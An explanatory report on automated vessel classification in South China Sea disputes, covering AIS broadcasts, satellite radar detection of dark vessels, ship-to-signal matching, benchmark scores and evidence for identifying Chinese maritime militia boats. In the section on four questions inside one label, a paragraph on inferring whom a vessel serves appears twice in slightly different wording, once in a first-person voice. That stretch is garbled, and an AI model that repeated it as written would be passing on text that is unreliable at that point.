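# Automated vessel classification and the risk of escalation in gray-zone maritime disputes

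## Disputed waters, the vessels in them and how ships are tracked

Automated vessel classification uses software to sort ships at sea into categories such as cargo ship, fishing boat, coast guard cutter or suspected militia vessel. The software analyzes the radio signals that ships broadcast and images taken from satellites, aircraft and shore stations. Coast guards and research groups want it because a patrol boat can inspect only one ship at a time, and the waters it patrols may hold hundreds.

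Some of those waters are disputed, and how a vessel is classified there matters politically. States often press their claims in what analysts call the gray zone, using pressure below the level of armed attack and frequently sending coast guards or civilian vessels. A fishing boat that blocks a supply run may be working for a government, or it may just be in the way. A commander who guesses wrong can turn a nuisance into a clash that then escalates. The South China Sea is the main setting for this problem, and the Taiwan Strait has a similar one.

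### Who claims what

China claims almost all of the South China Sea, and its claim overlaps with those of Brunei, Malaysia, the Philippines, Taiwan and Vietnam. China marks the claim on its maps with a dashed line. The Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, reports that the line encloses about 62% of the sea and that China has never definitively explained what it signifies.

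Most of the claimants have accepted the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), which gives a coastal state a territorial sea of 12 nautical miles (22 km) and an exclusive economic zone (EEZ) of up to 200 nautical miles (370 km). Within its EEZ, that state alone controls fishing and drilling. A habitable island generates both zones, a bare rock generates only the territorial sea, and a reef that is submerged at high tide generates neither.

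The Spratly Islands, in the south, consist of roughly 200 such features. China, Taiwan and Vietnam each claim all of them, while Brunei, Malaysia and the Philippines claim some. Vietnam occupies the most features, Taiwan occupies the largest one, and China occupies seven, on which it built artificial islands between 2013 and 2015. Across the South China Sea, five claimants have put more than 90 outposts on nearly 70 disputed reefs and islets, according to the *Island Tracker* database of the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative (AMTI) in Washington.

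Scarborough Shoal lies by itself further north, about 220 km off the Philippine coast. China, Taiwan and the Philippines claim it, and China has controlled it since a standoff with Philippine ships in 2012. China deposited its baselines for the shoal, the lines from which a state measures its territorial sea, with the United Nations in December 2024, and the Philippines deposited a rival chart in July 2026, as the Inquirer's *PH deposits Panatag Shoal chart with UN, despite China control* reports.

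In May 1999 the Philippines ran the *Sierra Madre*, an old tank-landing ship, aground on Second Thomas Shoal, and a detachment of marines still lives aboard. After a series of incidents in which Chinese vessels blocked supply boats, the two governments reached a provisional arrangement in July 2024, which they interpret differently. Xinhua's *China Coast Guard monitors latest Philippine resupply activity at Ren'ai Jiao* (2026), a Chinese state media report from October, says a delivery went ahead "with approval from the Chinese side" after the coast guard had "inquired and verified" the Philippine vessel. Interaksyon's *Philippines says China shoal deal needs no permission for resupply* (2026) gives Manila's position that it needs no such approval, so even identifying a supply boat at the shoal is a small assertion of authority.

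The Philippines took China to arbitration under UNCLOS in 2013, and China refused to take part. A five-member tribunal issued a unanimous award on 12 July 2016. The award is often attributed to the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, which only acted as the tribunal's registry. The Court's press release, *The South China Sea Arbitration* (2016), sets out the main findings. The tribunal found that China had no legal basis for historic rights to resources inside the dashed line. It also found that none of the Spratly Islands can generate an EEZ, which left Second Thomas Shoal, submerged at high tide, inside the Philippine EEZ. At Scarborough Shoal, it found that fishermen from both countries have traditional fishing rights and that China had violated those of the Filipinos. It also found that Chinese law enforcement vessels had unlawfully created a serious risk of collision by physically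 obstructing Philippine ships.

The tribunal did not rule on who owns any of the land, including the rocks at Scarborough Shoal. It also declined to judge the standoff around the *Sierra Madre*, because UNCLOS exempts military activities from compulsory settlement.

China rejects the entire 2016 arbitral award on the South China Sea. Its Foreign Ministry called the award "a piece of waste paper" in a statement on the tenth anniversary, which Global Times' *China rejects joint hype over South China Sea Arbitral Award* (2026) reproduces at length. The ministry argues that UNCLOS does not govern sovereignty over land and that China opted out of compulsory rulings on maritime boundaries in 2006. The tribunal's answer was that it had ruled on neither sovereignty nor boundaries, but this has not changed Beijing's position. Gomez (2026) reports in *Philippines commemorates 2016 South China Sea ruling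 rejected by Beijing* that the United States and other allies of Manila have used the ruling as a rallying call. Washington also has a direct stake because, under guidelines from 2023, an armed attack on a Philippine public vessel, including a coast guard ship, anywhere in the South China Sea would invoke its defense treaty with Manila.

A program that flags intrusions by raising an alert for every foreign patrol ship within 12 nautical miles of Scarborough Shoal needs a list of which ships are foreign. Manila and Beijing would each list the other's ships, so a Philippine program and a Chinese one could both work correctly while reporting each other's patrols as intruders.

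### The vessels

Navies operate in disputed waters, but coast guards and maritime militias do much of the coercion. The Congressional Research Service describes the China Coast Guard and maritime militia as regularly harassing and blocking Philippine coast guard and fishing vessels. Coast guard cutters are plainly state ships, but militia vessels are harder to classify. They look like civilian boats and sometimes fish, while their crews carry out tasks for a state's armed forces.

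AMTI's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Maritime Militia* divides China's militia in these waters into professional vessels and the Spratly Backbone Fishing Fleet, based on how the boats came to serve. Professional vessels generally follow more rigorous building specifications, with some explicitly military features. The Backbone fleet consists of commercial fishing boats that subsidy programs draw into militia work. To collect the subsidies, a boat must spend at least 280 days a year in the Spratlys. The Backbone fleet is the larger group, and together the two averaged 241 vessels a day in 2025 at the reefs AMTI monitors. AMTI's *All Together Now* suggests that the professional boats help patrol contested places such as Scarborough Shoal, while the Backbone boats mostly lie at anchor at Mischief and Whitsun reefs.

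Tanmen, a harbor on the Chinese island of Hainan, is home to both a professional fleet and Backbone boats, so a vessel's home port is not enough to tell which kind it is.

Vietnam also has a militia. BISI's *Dangerous Tides 2* dates its official creation to 2009 and describes it as a response to China's, though China's fleet is far larger.

Other crews are just fishing. In a study of satellite data from 2018, CSIS, the Washington think tank that houses AMTI, cites an estimate that more than half of the world's fishing vessels may operate in the South China Sea. The region's fisheries officially employ about 3.7 million people. Many Filipinos work from bancas, small wooden boats with an outrigger on each side. Fish stocks have fallen by 70 to 95 percent since the 1950s, which gives honest crews good reason to travel far into contested water. Some governments also pay their fishers to go there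 to bolster a claim. A subsidized fisher is not necessarily a militiaman, and there is no obvious line between the two.

By long custom, navies leave fishing boats alone, but a boat loses this legal protection if it supports military activities, as O'Neil and Shats (2026) point out in *Silent Shadows*, a study for the Institute for the Study of War.

### What a ship broadcasts

Most ship tracking starts with the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio transponder that reports a ship's identity and movements to anyone in range. It was designed for safety and traffic management, helping ships avoid collisions and ports plan arrivals. In December 2004, the safety committee of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), which regulates AIS, condemned the publication of AIS data on the web as a possible danger to ships and ports. Websites continued to publish the data, and analysts of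 gray-zone activity now rely heavily on AIS, although it was not designed to detect ships that report false information.

An AIS transmission combines instrument readings with information entered by people. The ship's navigation equipment supplies its position, course and speed automatically. Whoever sets up the transponder enters the ship's name, call sign, type, dimensions and MMSI, a nine-digit number that identifies the ship's radio station. One vessel may use several MMSIs over time, or even at once. The crew selects the navigational status, such as "at anchor" or "engaged in fishing", and enters the destination, expected arrival time and draught (how deep the ship sits in the water).

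Crews are often careless when they type in voyage details. *Revision of the Revised guidelines for the onboard operational use* (2026), a proposal that European governments and shipping bodies submitted to the IMO, examined 2,115 arrivals at the port of Rotterdam. Only 37% of the ships had entered the port's standard code as their destination, and the rest had written it in more than 30 other ways. Most ships did not give a unit for draught, and the time zone of the arrival times was uncertain. Presumably almost none of these crews were hiding anything, since they were sailing into one of Europe's biggest ports.

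O'Neil and Shats found that many Chinese-affiliated fishing boats in the South China Sea broadcast a placeholder call sign such as "0" or "123456". Such an entry could be an attempt at concealment, or a crew member could have typed it to get past a setup screen. Deliberate falsification certainly happens, but a placeholder call sign alone does not prove it.

### Who must broadcast, and who may stay silent

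SOLAS, the international convention on safety at sea, requires certain ships to carry AIS. According to IMO's *AIS transponders*, these are ships of 300 gross tonnage or more on international voyages, cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more on domestic voyages, and passenger ships of any size. (Gross tonnage measures a ship's internal volume, not its weight.) A ship with AIS must keep it on at all times, except where international agreements or rules protect navigational information. An amendment in IMO's *Resolution MSC.583(111)* (2026) will let ships carry a newer system, VDES, instead of AIS from January 2028 unless enough governments object to block it. The size thresholds will stay the same.

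The SOLAS chapter that requires transponders does not bind warships or other government ships on non-commercial service, including coast guard cutters. It also lets each flag state, the country that registers a ship, decide how far the equipment rules apply to fishing vessels and very small ships, as the British guidance note *MGN 610* explains. A steel trawler well over 300 gross tonnage can therefore lawfully carry no transponder if its government allows it. National law can also be stricter. CSIS states that Chinese fishing ships in the South China Sea are legally required to transmit but rarely do.

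A vessel may therefore be silent for any of these reasons, none of them hostile:

- It has no transponder and no rule obliges it to have one. This covers most bancas and fishing dinghies.
- Its flag state has exempted it.
- It is a warship or a government ship.
- The master has switched the transponder off for safety, typically because of pirates.
- The equipment has failed, or it works and nobody picked up the signal. Shore stations hear only ships within a few dozen nautical miles, and satellites lose messages where many ships transmit at once.
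- The crew has found a good fishing ground and does not want company. Depending on the flag state's rules this may be illegal, but it is not a plot.

Although the term sounds sinister, analysts use "dark vessel" for any vessel that a sensor detects but that has no matching AIS broadcast, whatever the reason. O'Neil and Shats report that maritime authorities believe switching AIS off often points to illicit activity, and cite a US government estimate that vessels with disabled AIS accounted for about 6% of global fishing between 2017 and 2019. That is fair evidence about ships that turn off a transponder, but it doesn't apply to boats that never had one. CSIS attributes the lack of signals around the Spratlys largely to the small size and age of the boats, especially Philippine and Vietnamese ones, though it thinks many of the others go silent on purpose. A missing signal there is therefore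 weak evidence of what a boat is doing.

### Four questions inside one label

A radar satellite passing over Thitu Island, which the Philippines occupies, might detect a 50-meter hull that software then marks "suspected militia". That label combines answers to four separate questions, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

Sensors can detect whether a vessel is present, with some blind spots. According to CSIS, satellite radar readily picks up metal boats as short as six meters, but it misses wooden bancas and may show several boats tied side by side as one.

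Sensors can often identify a ship's type if the image is sharp enough. A good optical image, for example, will distinguish a trawler from a cutter. The AIS type field also helps if the ship broadcasts one and the entry is true.

Sensors can't measure whom a vessel serves. That depends on contracts, subsidy payments and chains of command, and an outsider has to infer it from the vessel's behavior. CSIS concluded that most of the large Chinese fishing boats in the Spratlys worked at least part-time for the militia, because they rarely fished, spent most of their time at anchor and gathered around other claimants' reefs. I see no easy innocent explanation for this behavior.

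No sensor can detect whom a vessel serves. That depends on contracts, subsidy payments and chains of command, so outsiders have to infer it from the vessel's behavior. CSIS concluded that most of the large Chinese fishing boats in the Spratlys worked at least part-time for the militia, because they rarely fished, spent most of their time at anchor and gathered around other claimants' reefs. Such evidence is strong for a whole fleet but much weaker for a single boat. In AMTI's *Behind the Curtain*, a study of Hainan's militia, for example, gaps in the AIS tracks made it impossible to say for sure whether most of the vessels registered outside the city of Sansha spent most of their sea time on militia work.

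A sensor also cannot determine what a vessel intends. The boat off Thitu might be watching the island, waiting for orders to block a supply run, or riding out bad weather. Its movements over the next few hours or a radio call may help narrow the options, but a single image will not. Confirming that it is a militia boat would not settle the question, because militia boats spend most of their days doing nothing in particular.

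The label "suspected militia" is right only if every judgment behind it is right, so uncertainty grows with each step. Suppose, for illustration, that the software is 95% sure that a radar return is a ship, 90% sure that the ship, if real, is a fishing trawler, and 70% sure that such a trawler, in that place, works for the militia. The chance that all three hold is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.70, or about 60%, and this does not account for uncertainty about the vessel's intent. An operator who sees only the label cannot tell which judgment was the least certain.

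"Automated" covers two different ways of producing such a label. One is a fixed rule that a person writes. For example, AMTI's analysts count vessels in satellite images of certain reefs as militia only if they are between 45 and 65 meters long, since few other boats in those waters are that size. They used the rule to count a fleet, but a computer could also apply it instantly to raise an alarm. Anyone can read the rule and see what it will miss. Backbone boats may be as short as 35 meters, so it excludes those under 45 meters.

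The other way is a trained model, which learns its own criteria from examples. Starboard Maritime Intelligence, a company that supplied data for O'Neil and Shats, uses machine learning models alongside other algorithms to detect events such as port visits, fishing and meetings between ships. A model can catch patterns that nobody would think to write into a rule, but its criteria are much harder to inspect. It also needs labeled examples. To train one to tell militia boats from fishing boats, somebody must first decide which boats in the training data were militia, without a sensor that shows whether a boat is militia.

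## Finding vessels that do not broadcast their position

A boat with its AIS transponder off, or with none aboard, still reflects radar and sunlight. The usual way to find one is to mark every ship in a satellite image and remove those that match an AIS signal. The remaining ships are called dark vessels. Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024) describe a well-documented version of this method in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, a *Nature* study that applied it to five years of images of the world's coastal waters. Several of them work at Global Fishing Watch, a Washington nonprofit that maps activity at sea.

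### From an image to a list of ships

Most systems start with synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which images the sea surface from satellites day and night, even through cloud. The *Nature* study used free images from the European Space Agency's Sentinel-1 satellites. Their resolution is about 20 meters, so a 50-meter trawler appears as a few bright pixels. A person can recognize a boat in optical satellite images, and the free ones from Sentinel-2 are twice as sharp, but optical satellites need daylight and a clear sky.

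The software then looks for bright spots. A steel hull sends a strong echo back to the satellite and flat water sends back little, so the program compares each pixel with a ring of sea around it and flags the pixel if

brightness > μ + n × σ

where μ is the average brightness of the ring, σ is its standard deviation (how much the brightness varies) and n sets how strict the test is. If the surrounding sea averages 100 units with a standard deviation of 10, and n is 22, only a pixel brighter than 320 counts. In choppy water σ grows and the bar rises with it. The *Nature* team set n between 14 and 24, depending on the satellite and the year, so that the test caught about 60% of vessels between 15 and 20 meters long. A lower n would catch more small boats, along with more waves.

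Many bright spots are not ships. A neural network trained on about 12,000 hand-checked examples examines a small image tile around each spot and estimates whether a real object is there. It was right 97.5% of the time on test data. The program removes oil platforms and wind turbines by dropping anything that appears in the same place in image after image. It also ignores everything within a kilometer of the shore. Cars can still cause false detections because movement shifts an object's apparent position in a radar image, so a car on a coastal highway can show up in the sea more than a kilometer from the road. A filter for cars removed about 1% of all detections.

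The filter for fixed objects, such as oil platforms, also removed ships that had been at anchor for a long time. This had little effect on a study of moving traffic. But the Backbone fleet in the Spratlys mostly lies at anchor, so the same filter could remove part of it.

The network's length estimates had a typical error of about 22 meters. AMTI's rule for counting militia boats covers lengths from 45 to 65 meters, so a typical error at this resolution is larger than that entire 20-meter range. A second model classifies vessels as fishing or non-fishing with 90.5% accuracy. It doesn't use the ship's shape, only the estimated length and maps of the surrounding 100 km or so, including depth, distance from port, water temperature and usual traffic. In effect, it estimates whether vessels of that size tend to fish in that kind of place. The team trained it on ships that broadcast their position,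 and expects it to mistake some fishing vessels for other ships in areas where few vessels broadcast, such as Southeast Asia.

### Matching ships to signals

A satellite takes its image at one instant, while a ship's AIS reports may reach a receiver minutes or hours before and after. The program has to estimate where each broadcasting ship was when the satellite passed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an image from 06:00 shows an object about 48 meters long, and two broadcasting ships were nearby. The search radius grows by 100 meters for every minute since a ship's last report, to allow for straying.

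| | Ship A | Ship B |
|---|---|---|
| Last AIS report | 05:48 | 05:56 |
| Time gap | 12 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Reported speed | 10 knots | 5 knots |
| Distance traveled since the report | 3.7 km | 0.6 km |
| Search radius | 1,200 m | 400 m |
| Distance from expected position to the object | 900 m | 800 m |
| Length | 52 m | 140 m |

A knot is 1.852 km per hour, so ship A covers 10 × 1.852 × 12/60 = 3.7 km in its 12 minutes, and the program places it that far along its course. The program matches the object to A because it falls inside A's search radius and outside ship B's. The object lies closer to B's expected position, but choosing B for that reason would probably be a mistake. B had only four minutes to stray, and if the object lay straight ahead, B would have needed more than 11 knots to get there. A only had to slow down a little and turn slightly.

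Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues (2022) replaced the circle with 1,296 probability maps in *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar*, a study of tuna boats in the Indian and Pacific oceans. They built the maps from a year of AIS data, about 10 billion positions, by recording where ships of each class and speed went after a given interval. Each pairing of a ship and an object gets a score, the probability per square kilometer that the ship was at the object's location.

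A bell curve gives a rough idea of the scores in the example. If *d* is the distance from the expected position and *s* is half the search radius, the score is

p = exp(−d² / 2s²) / (2πs²)

This gives about 0.14 per square kilometer for ship A and 0.0013 for ship B, so A is the better match by a factor of about a hundred. The program accepts the best pair, removes both from the pool and repeats. The version in the *Nature* study also lowers the score when the lengths differ, which would reduce B's score further.

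The program also needs a minimum score, below which it declares an object unmatched. Kroodsma and colleagues reasoned that a match is credible only if the broadcasting ship is more likely to be at that spot than a silent ship or a false echo. The minimum should therefore roughly equal the density of unmatched objects in the area, which was about 0.000025 per square kilometer in their Indian Ocean region. Ship B's score is well above that. If ship A had been absent and the program had ignored length, it would have matched the object to B and left a dark vessel off the list.

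In crowded water, by contrast, even a good score can be too low. Around a reef with 50 silent boats in 100 square kilometers, the density is 0.5 boats per square kilometer, so ship A's score of 0.14 falls short and position alone cannot settle the match. The tuna grounds were much emptier. Of 493 radar detections there, 391 matched a broadcasting vessel and 102 did not, and only nine likely matches were ambiguous.

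Cruder rules are still used for some purposes. To label training images, *Enhancing Maritime Domain Awareness using Latent Space Representations* (2026) takes each ship's AIS report closest in time to the image, up to 20 minutes away, and moves the reported position to the nearest peak in radar brightness within 500 meters. A ship making 10 knots covers 500 meters in under two minutes, so the rule would miss ship A in the example, whose last report came from at least 2.8 km away from the object. It could even choose ship B if B's last report came from within 500 meters of the object. The "no vessel" training examples come from patches of sea where AIS shows no ship. If a dark vessel is in one of them, the model is trained to classify that patch as empty water.

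### How well the models perform

The common yardstick dates from 2022, when Paolo, Lin and colleagues published *xView3-SAR*, a set of 991 Sentinel-1 images with 243,018 labeled objects. Global Fishing Watch and the US Defense Innovation Unit had used it for a competition in 2021 that drew more than 2,000 entrants. It measured five tasks, four of them with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged objects that are real) and recall (the share of real objects that the program finds):

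F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If 100 ships are present and a program flags 100 objects, 77 of which are ships, it has found 77% of the ships, 77% of the objects it flagged are ships, and its F1 score is 0.77.

| Task | Score |
|---|---|
| Detecting objects of any kind | 0.77 |
| Detecting objects within 2 km of shore | 0.53 |
| Telling vessels from fixed structures | 0.94 |
| Telling fishing from other vessels | 0.84 |
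| Estimating length (1 minus the average percentage error) | 0.70 |

The program was good at telling whether an object was a ship, but finding the object was harder, especially near land, where all the entries did poorly. Bai, Li and colleagues (2024) later tried six standard detectors on the same data in *FAD-SAR*. None scored above 0.14 near shore, partly because the team had trained them only on the most certain labels. The xView3 images also come from European and West African waters, so a model that did well on them has not been tested on the wooden boats and reef anchorages of the Spratlys.

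Newer models do much better on some tasks. *SARATR-X-v2* (2026) compares programs that identify a ship's type in FUSAR-Ship, a set of radar images from the Chinese satellite Gaofen-3. A general-purpose image model from 2021 got 60.8% right, and a radar model from 2025 got 92.9%. But these images have a resolution of one to two meters, and each is already cropped to a single ship. *Lightweight CNNs for Embedded SAR Ship Target Detection and Classification* (2025) reports F1 scores of 0.97 and 0.98 for a model small enough to run in real time on a programmable chip, which could eventually let satellites detect ships onboard. The model was trained and tested on 12 images, all of the port of São Paulo.

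Detectors still perform worse near shore. *Pretraining Linear-Time Foundation Models on Information-Thin SAR Images* (2026) describes a model that beat the best specialized detectors on four benchmarks but still scored 6.4 points lower inshore than offshore, on a scale of 100. The paper attributes the gap to crowding, since inshore images contain more ships, and finds that clutter from land matters only in busy harbors. If that is right, a packed anchorage at a remote reef could be as hard for a detector as a port. Scores from different datasets are not comparable, so it is unclear how much a current model would improve on the 0.53 from xView3.

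### Which silent ships should have been broadcasting

The international AIS rule depends on gross tonnage, so some ships on the unmatched list had no duty to transmit. In *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets* (July 2026), Paltrinieri, Diecidue and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano argue that software must therefore estimate the tonnage of each unmatched ship before treating its missing AIS signal as a warning sign.

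Tonnage depends on internal volume, but a radar image shows little more than a ship's outline from above. The method therefore works in two stages. A neural network finds the ship, estimates its length and width, and classes it as general cargo, bulk carrier or fishing vessel. The program then looks up the most similar ships in a table of about 8,000 vessels of known tonnage and estimates the ship's tonnage from them. The table lookup alone has an average error of 21%. The error is around 4% for bulk carriers and 25 to 28% for fishing vessels, presumably because fishing boats of the same length vary more in build.

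The errors grow once the measurements come from radar. On a small set of images with 10-meter pixels, the program's tonnage estimate was off by 14% on average when it used the ships' true dimensions, and by 58% when it used its own length and width estimates, which were each off by about 18%. Volume grows roughly with the cube of a ship's size, so a hull measured 18% too large in every dimension has its volume overestimated by about 64% (1.18³ ≈ 1.64). With an error of 58%, a 250-ton boat that falls under the threshold could be estimated at 395 tons and go on the list, and a 500-ton ship could be estimated at 210 tons and drop off it.

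The second problem is legal, and better measurements would not fix it. Flag states set their own rules for fishing vessels, so a 400-ton trawler that does not broadcast its position may be acting lawfully under one flag but not under another, and radar does not show a vessel's flag. A filter that followed the rules exactly would also clear coast guard cutters, which are among the ships a government most wants to know about in a disputed area. The Milan method is better suited to policing merchant shipping, for which the international thresholds were written, than to monitoring the Spratlys.

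Sharma (2026) suggests a more modest way to present the list in *Dark VesselNet*, which treats an unmatched object as a disagreement between sensors that a person should review. The paper also recommends that software report an ambiguous match as ambiguous instead of forcing a choice. That would suit the crowded reef, where the most the software can correctly report is often "one of these four". *Dark VesselNet* is a software design that has tests for its components but no measured accuracy on real ships.

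### Where the mistakes come from

Small wooden boats are the hardest to detect. In the *Nature* study, radar detected more than 95% of vessels over 50 meters long and around 80% of those between 25 and 50 meters, and the rate fell steeply below that. It missed most boats under 15 meters, especially wooden and fiberglass ones, which reflect radar poorly. Rough water also hides small echoes. A radar image of the waters off a contested reef will therefore tend to show the steel Chinese hulls and miss the Philippine bancas among them, and treating it as a complete count would badly understate the Philippine share of the boats.

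Analysts can correct a vessel count for the small ships that radar misses, though they cannot recover those ships' positions. In the Indian Ocean, Kroodsma and colleagues had 88 radar detections that matched no broadcasting vessel. After this correction, they estimated that about 172 vessels were not broadcasting, give or take 30.

Near the shore, rocks, piers and surf produce echoes like those of boats, and coastlines move with the tide, so Paolo and colleagues left out the first kilometer from shore. In the Spratlys, however, boats are often within a kilometer of a reef.

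Radar may show boats tied side by side as a single object. Six boats, each 50 meters long and 8 meters wide, would form an object about 50 meters square. If one of them broadcasts its position, the program matches that signal to the whole object and misses the five silent boats. Boats that are close but not touching are also harder to detect, because a bright neighbor raises the background against which the program tests each pixel. Detection rates fell when vessels were less than about a kilometer apart.

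The time between satellite images also limits detection. A Sentinel-1 satellite repeats its track every 12 days, and a pair of them covers most coasts about every six. One of the original pair stopped working in December 2021. A boat making 10 knots travels about 440 km in a day, so a detection from last week is very little help in finding the boat now. A boat that arrives after one pass and leaves before the next never appears in the images.

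False alarms are rarer than misses. The *Nature* study put the upper limit at 5.4 false detections per 10,000 square kilometers, or about 2% of the total. That rate hardly affects a world map, but it could mean up to 54 false detections over 100,000 square kilometers, which matters more to a coast guard with only a few cutters to send.

### How much fishing goes untracked

The *Nature* study estimated that 72 to 76% of the world's industrial fishing vessels were not publicly tracked between 2017 and 2021, compared with 21 to 30% of other vessels. At any given moment, the area covered by the satellites held about 63,300 detectable vessels, and about 30,000 of them had no matching public signal. The percentages are ranges because the team did not know how many of those 30,000 were fishing vessels and tried different assumptions.

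A vessel can be "not publicly tracked" without having turned off its transponder. Some vessels transmit where satellites receive AIS poorly, which the team thinks may explain many of the untracked cargo and energy vessels in Asia. Governments can also withhold signals that shore stations pick up, as Reuters reported in 2021 about a Chinese data law. Some fishing boats report their position only to their own government, through a private satellite link called a vessel monitoring system. The study misses most boats under 15 meters, which seldom carry AIS, so the share of all boats that go untracked is probably higher than the study's estimate.

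A later estimate is slightly lower. *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing* (Seguin, Le Manach and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) found that 67% of the industrial fishing vessels detected in coastal marine protected areas worldwide from 2022 to 2024 were untracked. *Most industrial fishing in marine protected areas goes unmonitored*, a University of Montpellier article on the same research, reports about the same share in unprotected waters. This study and the earlier one cover different areas, so the lower figure does not establish that more boats now broadcast. On either estimate, most industrial fishing vessels are dark, so an alarm triggered by every dark fishing vessel would go off almost constantly.

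Coverage has improved since then. Global Fishing Watch's *In landmark year for ocean transparency* reports that adding Sentinel-2 optical images in 2025 roughly tripled the organization's detection capacity and picked up boats that radar had missed. According to its *A Research Roadmap* (2026), commercial images now let Global Fishing Watch search coastal waters for small-scale fishing boats every one to three weeks. It has detected vessels more than 100 million times and describes classifying those vessels as the next step. It is also experimenting with AI agents that watch for suspicious movements near marine reserves, and human analysts review everything the agents flag.

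### Systems in use

The Philippines relies mostly on other countries' data. In October 2023 Canada agreed to give the Philippines free access to its Dark Vessel Detection system, which uses satellites to find ships that have switched off AIS. The data goes to the National Coast Watch Center, which coordinates maritime intelligence between Philippine agencies. CSIS's *The Philippine Coast Guard's Modernization* adds that the European Union opened its information-sharing system, IORIS, to the coast guard in 2023. Since 2021 the coast guard, the navy and the fisheries bureau have also used SeaVision, a free American web tool that combines satellite images with transponder signals.

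Much of this comes from *Assessment of the Philippines' Maritime Domain Awareness Capabilities* (2024) by SCSPI, a Chinese think tank openly hostile to the arrangement. The report says the Philippine Coast Guard has several times announced that it used the Canadian system to catch Chinese vessels turning off their AIS. It also accuses the United States and others of giving Manila misleading data along with accurate data, but offers no example. The accusation is a reason to expect Beijing to dismiss a detection that reaches Manila through a foreign system, however good the image.

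Other governments in the region are still mostly buying sensors. *Closing the Gap*, a January 2026 commentary by Eric Ang and Chong De Xian for RSIS, a research school in Singapore, surveys their efforts. Indonesia is building a national system to link its command centers, Malaysia is extending its coastal radar, and Japan is supplying coastal radars to the Philippine Navy. Vietnam requires fishing boats to carry vessel monitoring systems, so its government may be tracking a boat that every other government's software lists as dark.

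Ang and Chong conclude that Southeast Asian states have yet to integrate AI analytics into routine maritime operations. They blame institutions more than technology, citing agencies' overlapping mandates, some records that are not digital, and governments' sensitivity about sovereignty. The slow adoption limits the harm automated detection can do in the region for now, since in most operations rooms a person still combines the information by hand. It also means the region has little experience of how the tools fail.

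Less is public about China. The Strategist's *AI is changing Indo-Pacific naval operations* (2025), from an Australian policy institute, says that the Chinese navy and coast guard use AI to automate surveillance across disputed waters and to combine data in joint command centers, but it names no system and cites no evidence. Published research provides firmer evidence. The makers of FUSAR-Ship, a dataset published in a Chinese journal in 2020, matched radar images of ships from the Gaofen-3 satellite to AIS reports. Chinese researchers have thus had the basic technique, with images about ten times sharper than Sentinel-1's, for at least six years. It is not publicly known whether coast guard cutters at Scarborough Shoal receive the results.

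## Telling militia vessels from fishing boats

Detecting a boat, or even reading the name on its hull, does not show whether it works for a state. Taiwan's coast guard faced this problem in August 2026, when a Chinese fishing boat, the *Minfudingyu 07902*, appeared off the island's Pacific coast near a Chinese coast guard cutter and a research ship. Apex Aviation, a private company that flies its own patrols, recorded the three vessels by radar, infrared camera and AIS and labeled the fishing boat as militia. *China militia boat spotted for first time off Taiwan's east coast* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Apex's security director cautioned that one tracking could not determine the vessels' missions or whether they were coordinating. MarineLink's *China Militia Boats Expand 'Battlefield Prep', says Taiwan* (2026) reports that Taiwan's coast guard nonetheless sent a patrol boat to drive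 the fishing boat away and put it on a priority watchlist, because it showed the "characteristics" of militia activity.

All methods of sorting these boats, manual or automated, rely on such characteristics. They differ in which ones they use and in how their results could be checked.

### Evidence about a single boat

China does not publish a roster of its militia boats, and Chinese sources seldom acknowledge the militia ties of individual boats, according to *No Ordinary Boats* by Martinson, a researcher at the US Naval War College. Classifiers therefore lack ground truth, a set of cases whose correct answers are already known.

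In 2021 AMTI and the Center for Advanced Defense Studies, a research group, drew up a list of indicators to stand in for it. Either of two strong indicators was enough to put a boat on the list of identified militia vessels:

- Chinese-language media had linked the boat by name to the militia.
- Someone had observed the boat loitering at a disputed reef without fishing, or taking part in a known militia deployment.

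The project used four weaker indicators to label a boat "likely" militia: links to known militia boats, unusually large subsidies, unusual size or crewing, and state ownership. It listed 122 identified militia vessels and 52 likely ones.

Analysts can judge whether a boat is fishing more easily for some types than for others. A trawler fishes by towing a net, so a stationary trawler is not fishing. A falling-net vessel attracts fish with bright lights and drops a net from long arms, which it can do while stationary. Its AIS track looks much the same whether it is working or idle, so an analyst needs a picture that shows whether the arms are out. Militia boats are often easier to judge because they "raft up", staying tied together in a line for weeks. AMTI sees no commercial reason for a large fishing fleet to do that.

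The weaker indicators can mislead a program that uses them one at a time. Ordinary boats licensed for the Spratlys also receive fuel subsidies, so a subsidy alone shows little. The highest rate is stronger evidence because it lets an owner profit without catching any fish. It comes to 24,175 yuan a day, or about 6.8 million yuan for 280 days, while an average boat there costs about 4 million yuan a year to run. A small crew is also suspicious, since a 58-meter falling-net boat normally needs about 15 fishermen and some large boats seem to carry far fewer. Screening owners for government links would miss most of the militia, because AMTI found no such link for most of the boats it had identified.

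Satellites played a small part in identifying the militia boats. The largest group was at Whitsun Reef, where about 200 Chinese vessels gathered in the spring of 2021. AMTI identified 103 militia vessels there, nearly all from photographs taken on the spot and from AIS signals that nearby ships had picked up. It identified only a few from satellite data alone.

The Whitsun signals also showed that many militia boats had been transmitting AIS in disputed waters, although analysts, including AMTI's, commonly believed that most switched it off or falsified it. The boats used Class B transponders, which are weaker and rarely picked up by satellites, so their signals faded from commercial tracking sites as they sailed away from the shore stations on the Chinese coast. A program that relies on satellite AIS would record these boats as having gone dark.

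As a shortcut in the Spratlys, Martinson proposes treating every Backbone boat as militia. The evidence is circumstantial but good. According to an audit of Guangdong's fisheries bureau, the bureau shared responsibility for the Backbone fleet's "combat readiness training" with the provincial military command. A bank that financed 11 Backbone boats mentioned their "militia functions". A standard crew contract requires the men to obey military orders when the state requisitions the boat.

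Guangdong also publishes some of its fishing licenses. For 2021 it allotted 255 licenses for the Spratlys, 185 to Backbone boats and 70 to "ordinary" ones, and it named the ordinary boats. Martinson checked 23 Guangdong boats that AMTI had identified at Whitsun, and none was on the ordinary list. If the 23 had been drawn at random from the 255, the chance of that would have been less than one in a thousand, so ordinary boats evidently kept away from the gathering. This is the closest thing to an independent check on any of the methods, but it has gaps. A boat would also be missing from the list if it was an ordinary boat fishing without a license or if it had changed its name. Martinson suspects that five of the boats at Whitsun had changed their names.

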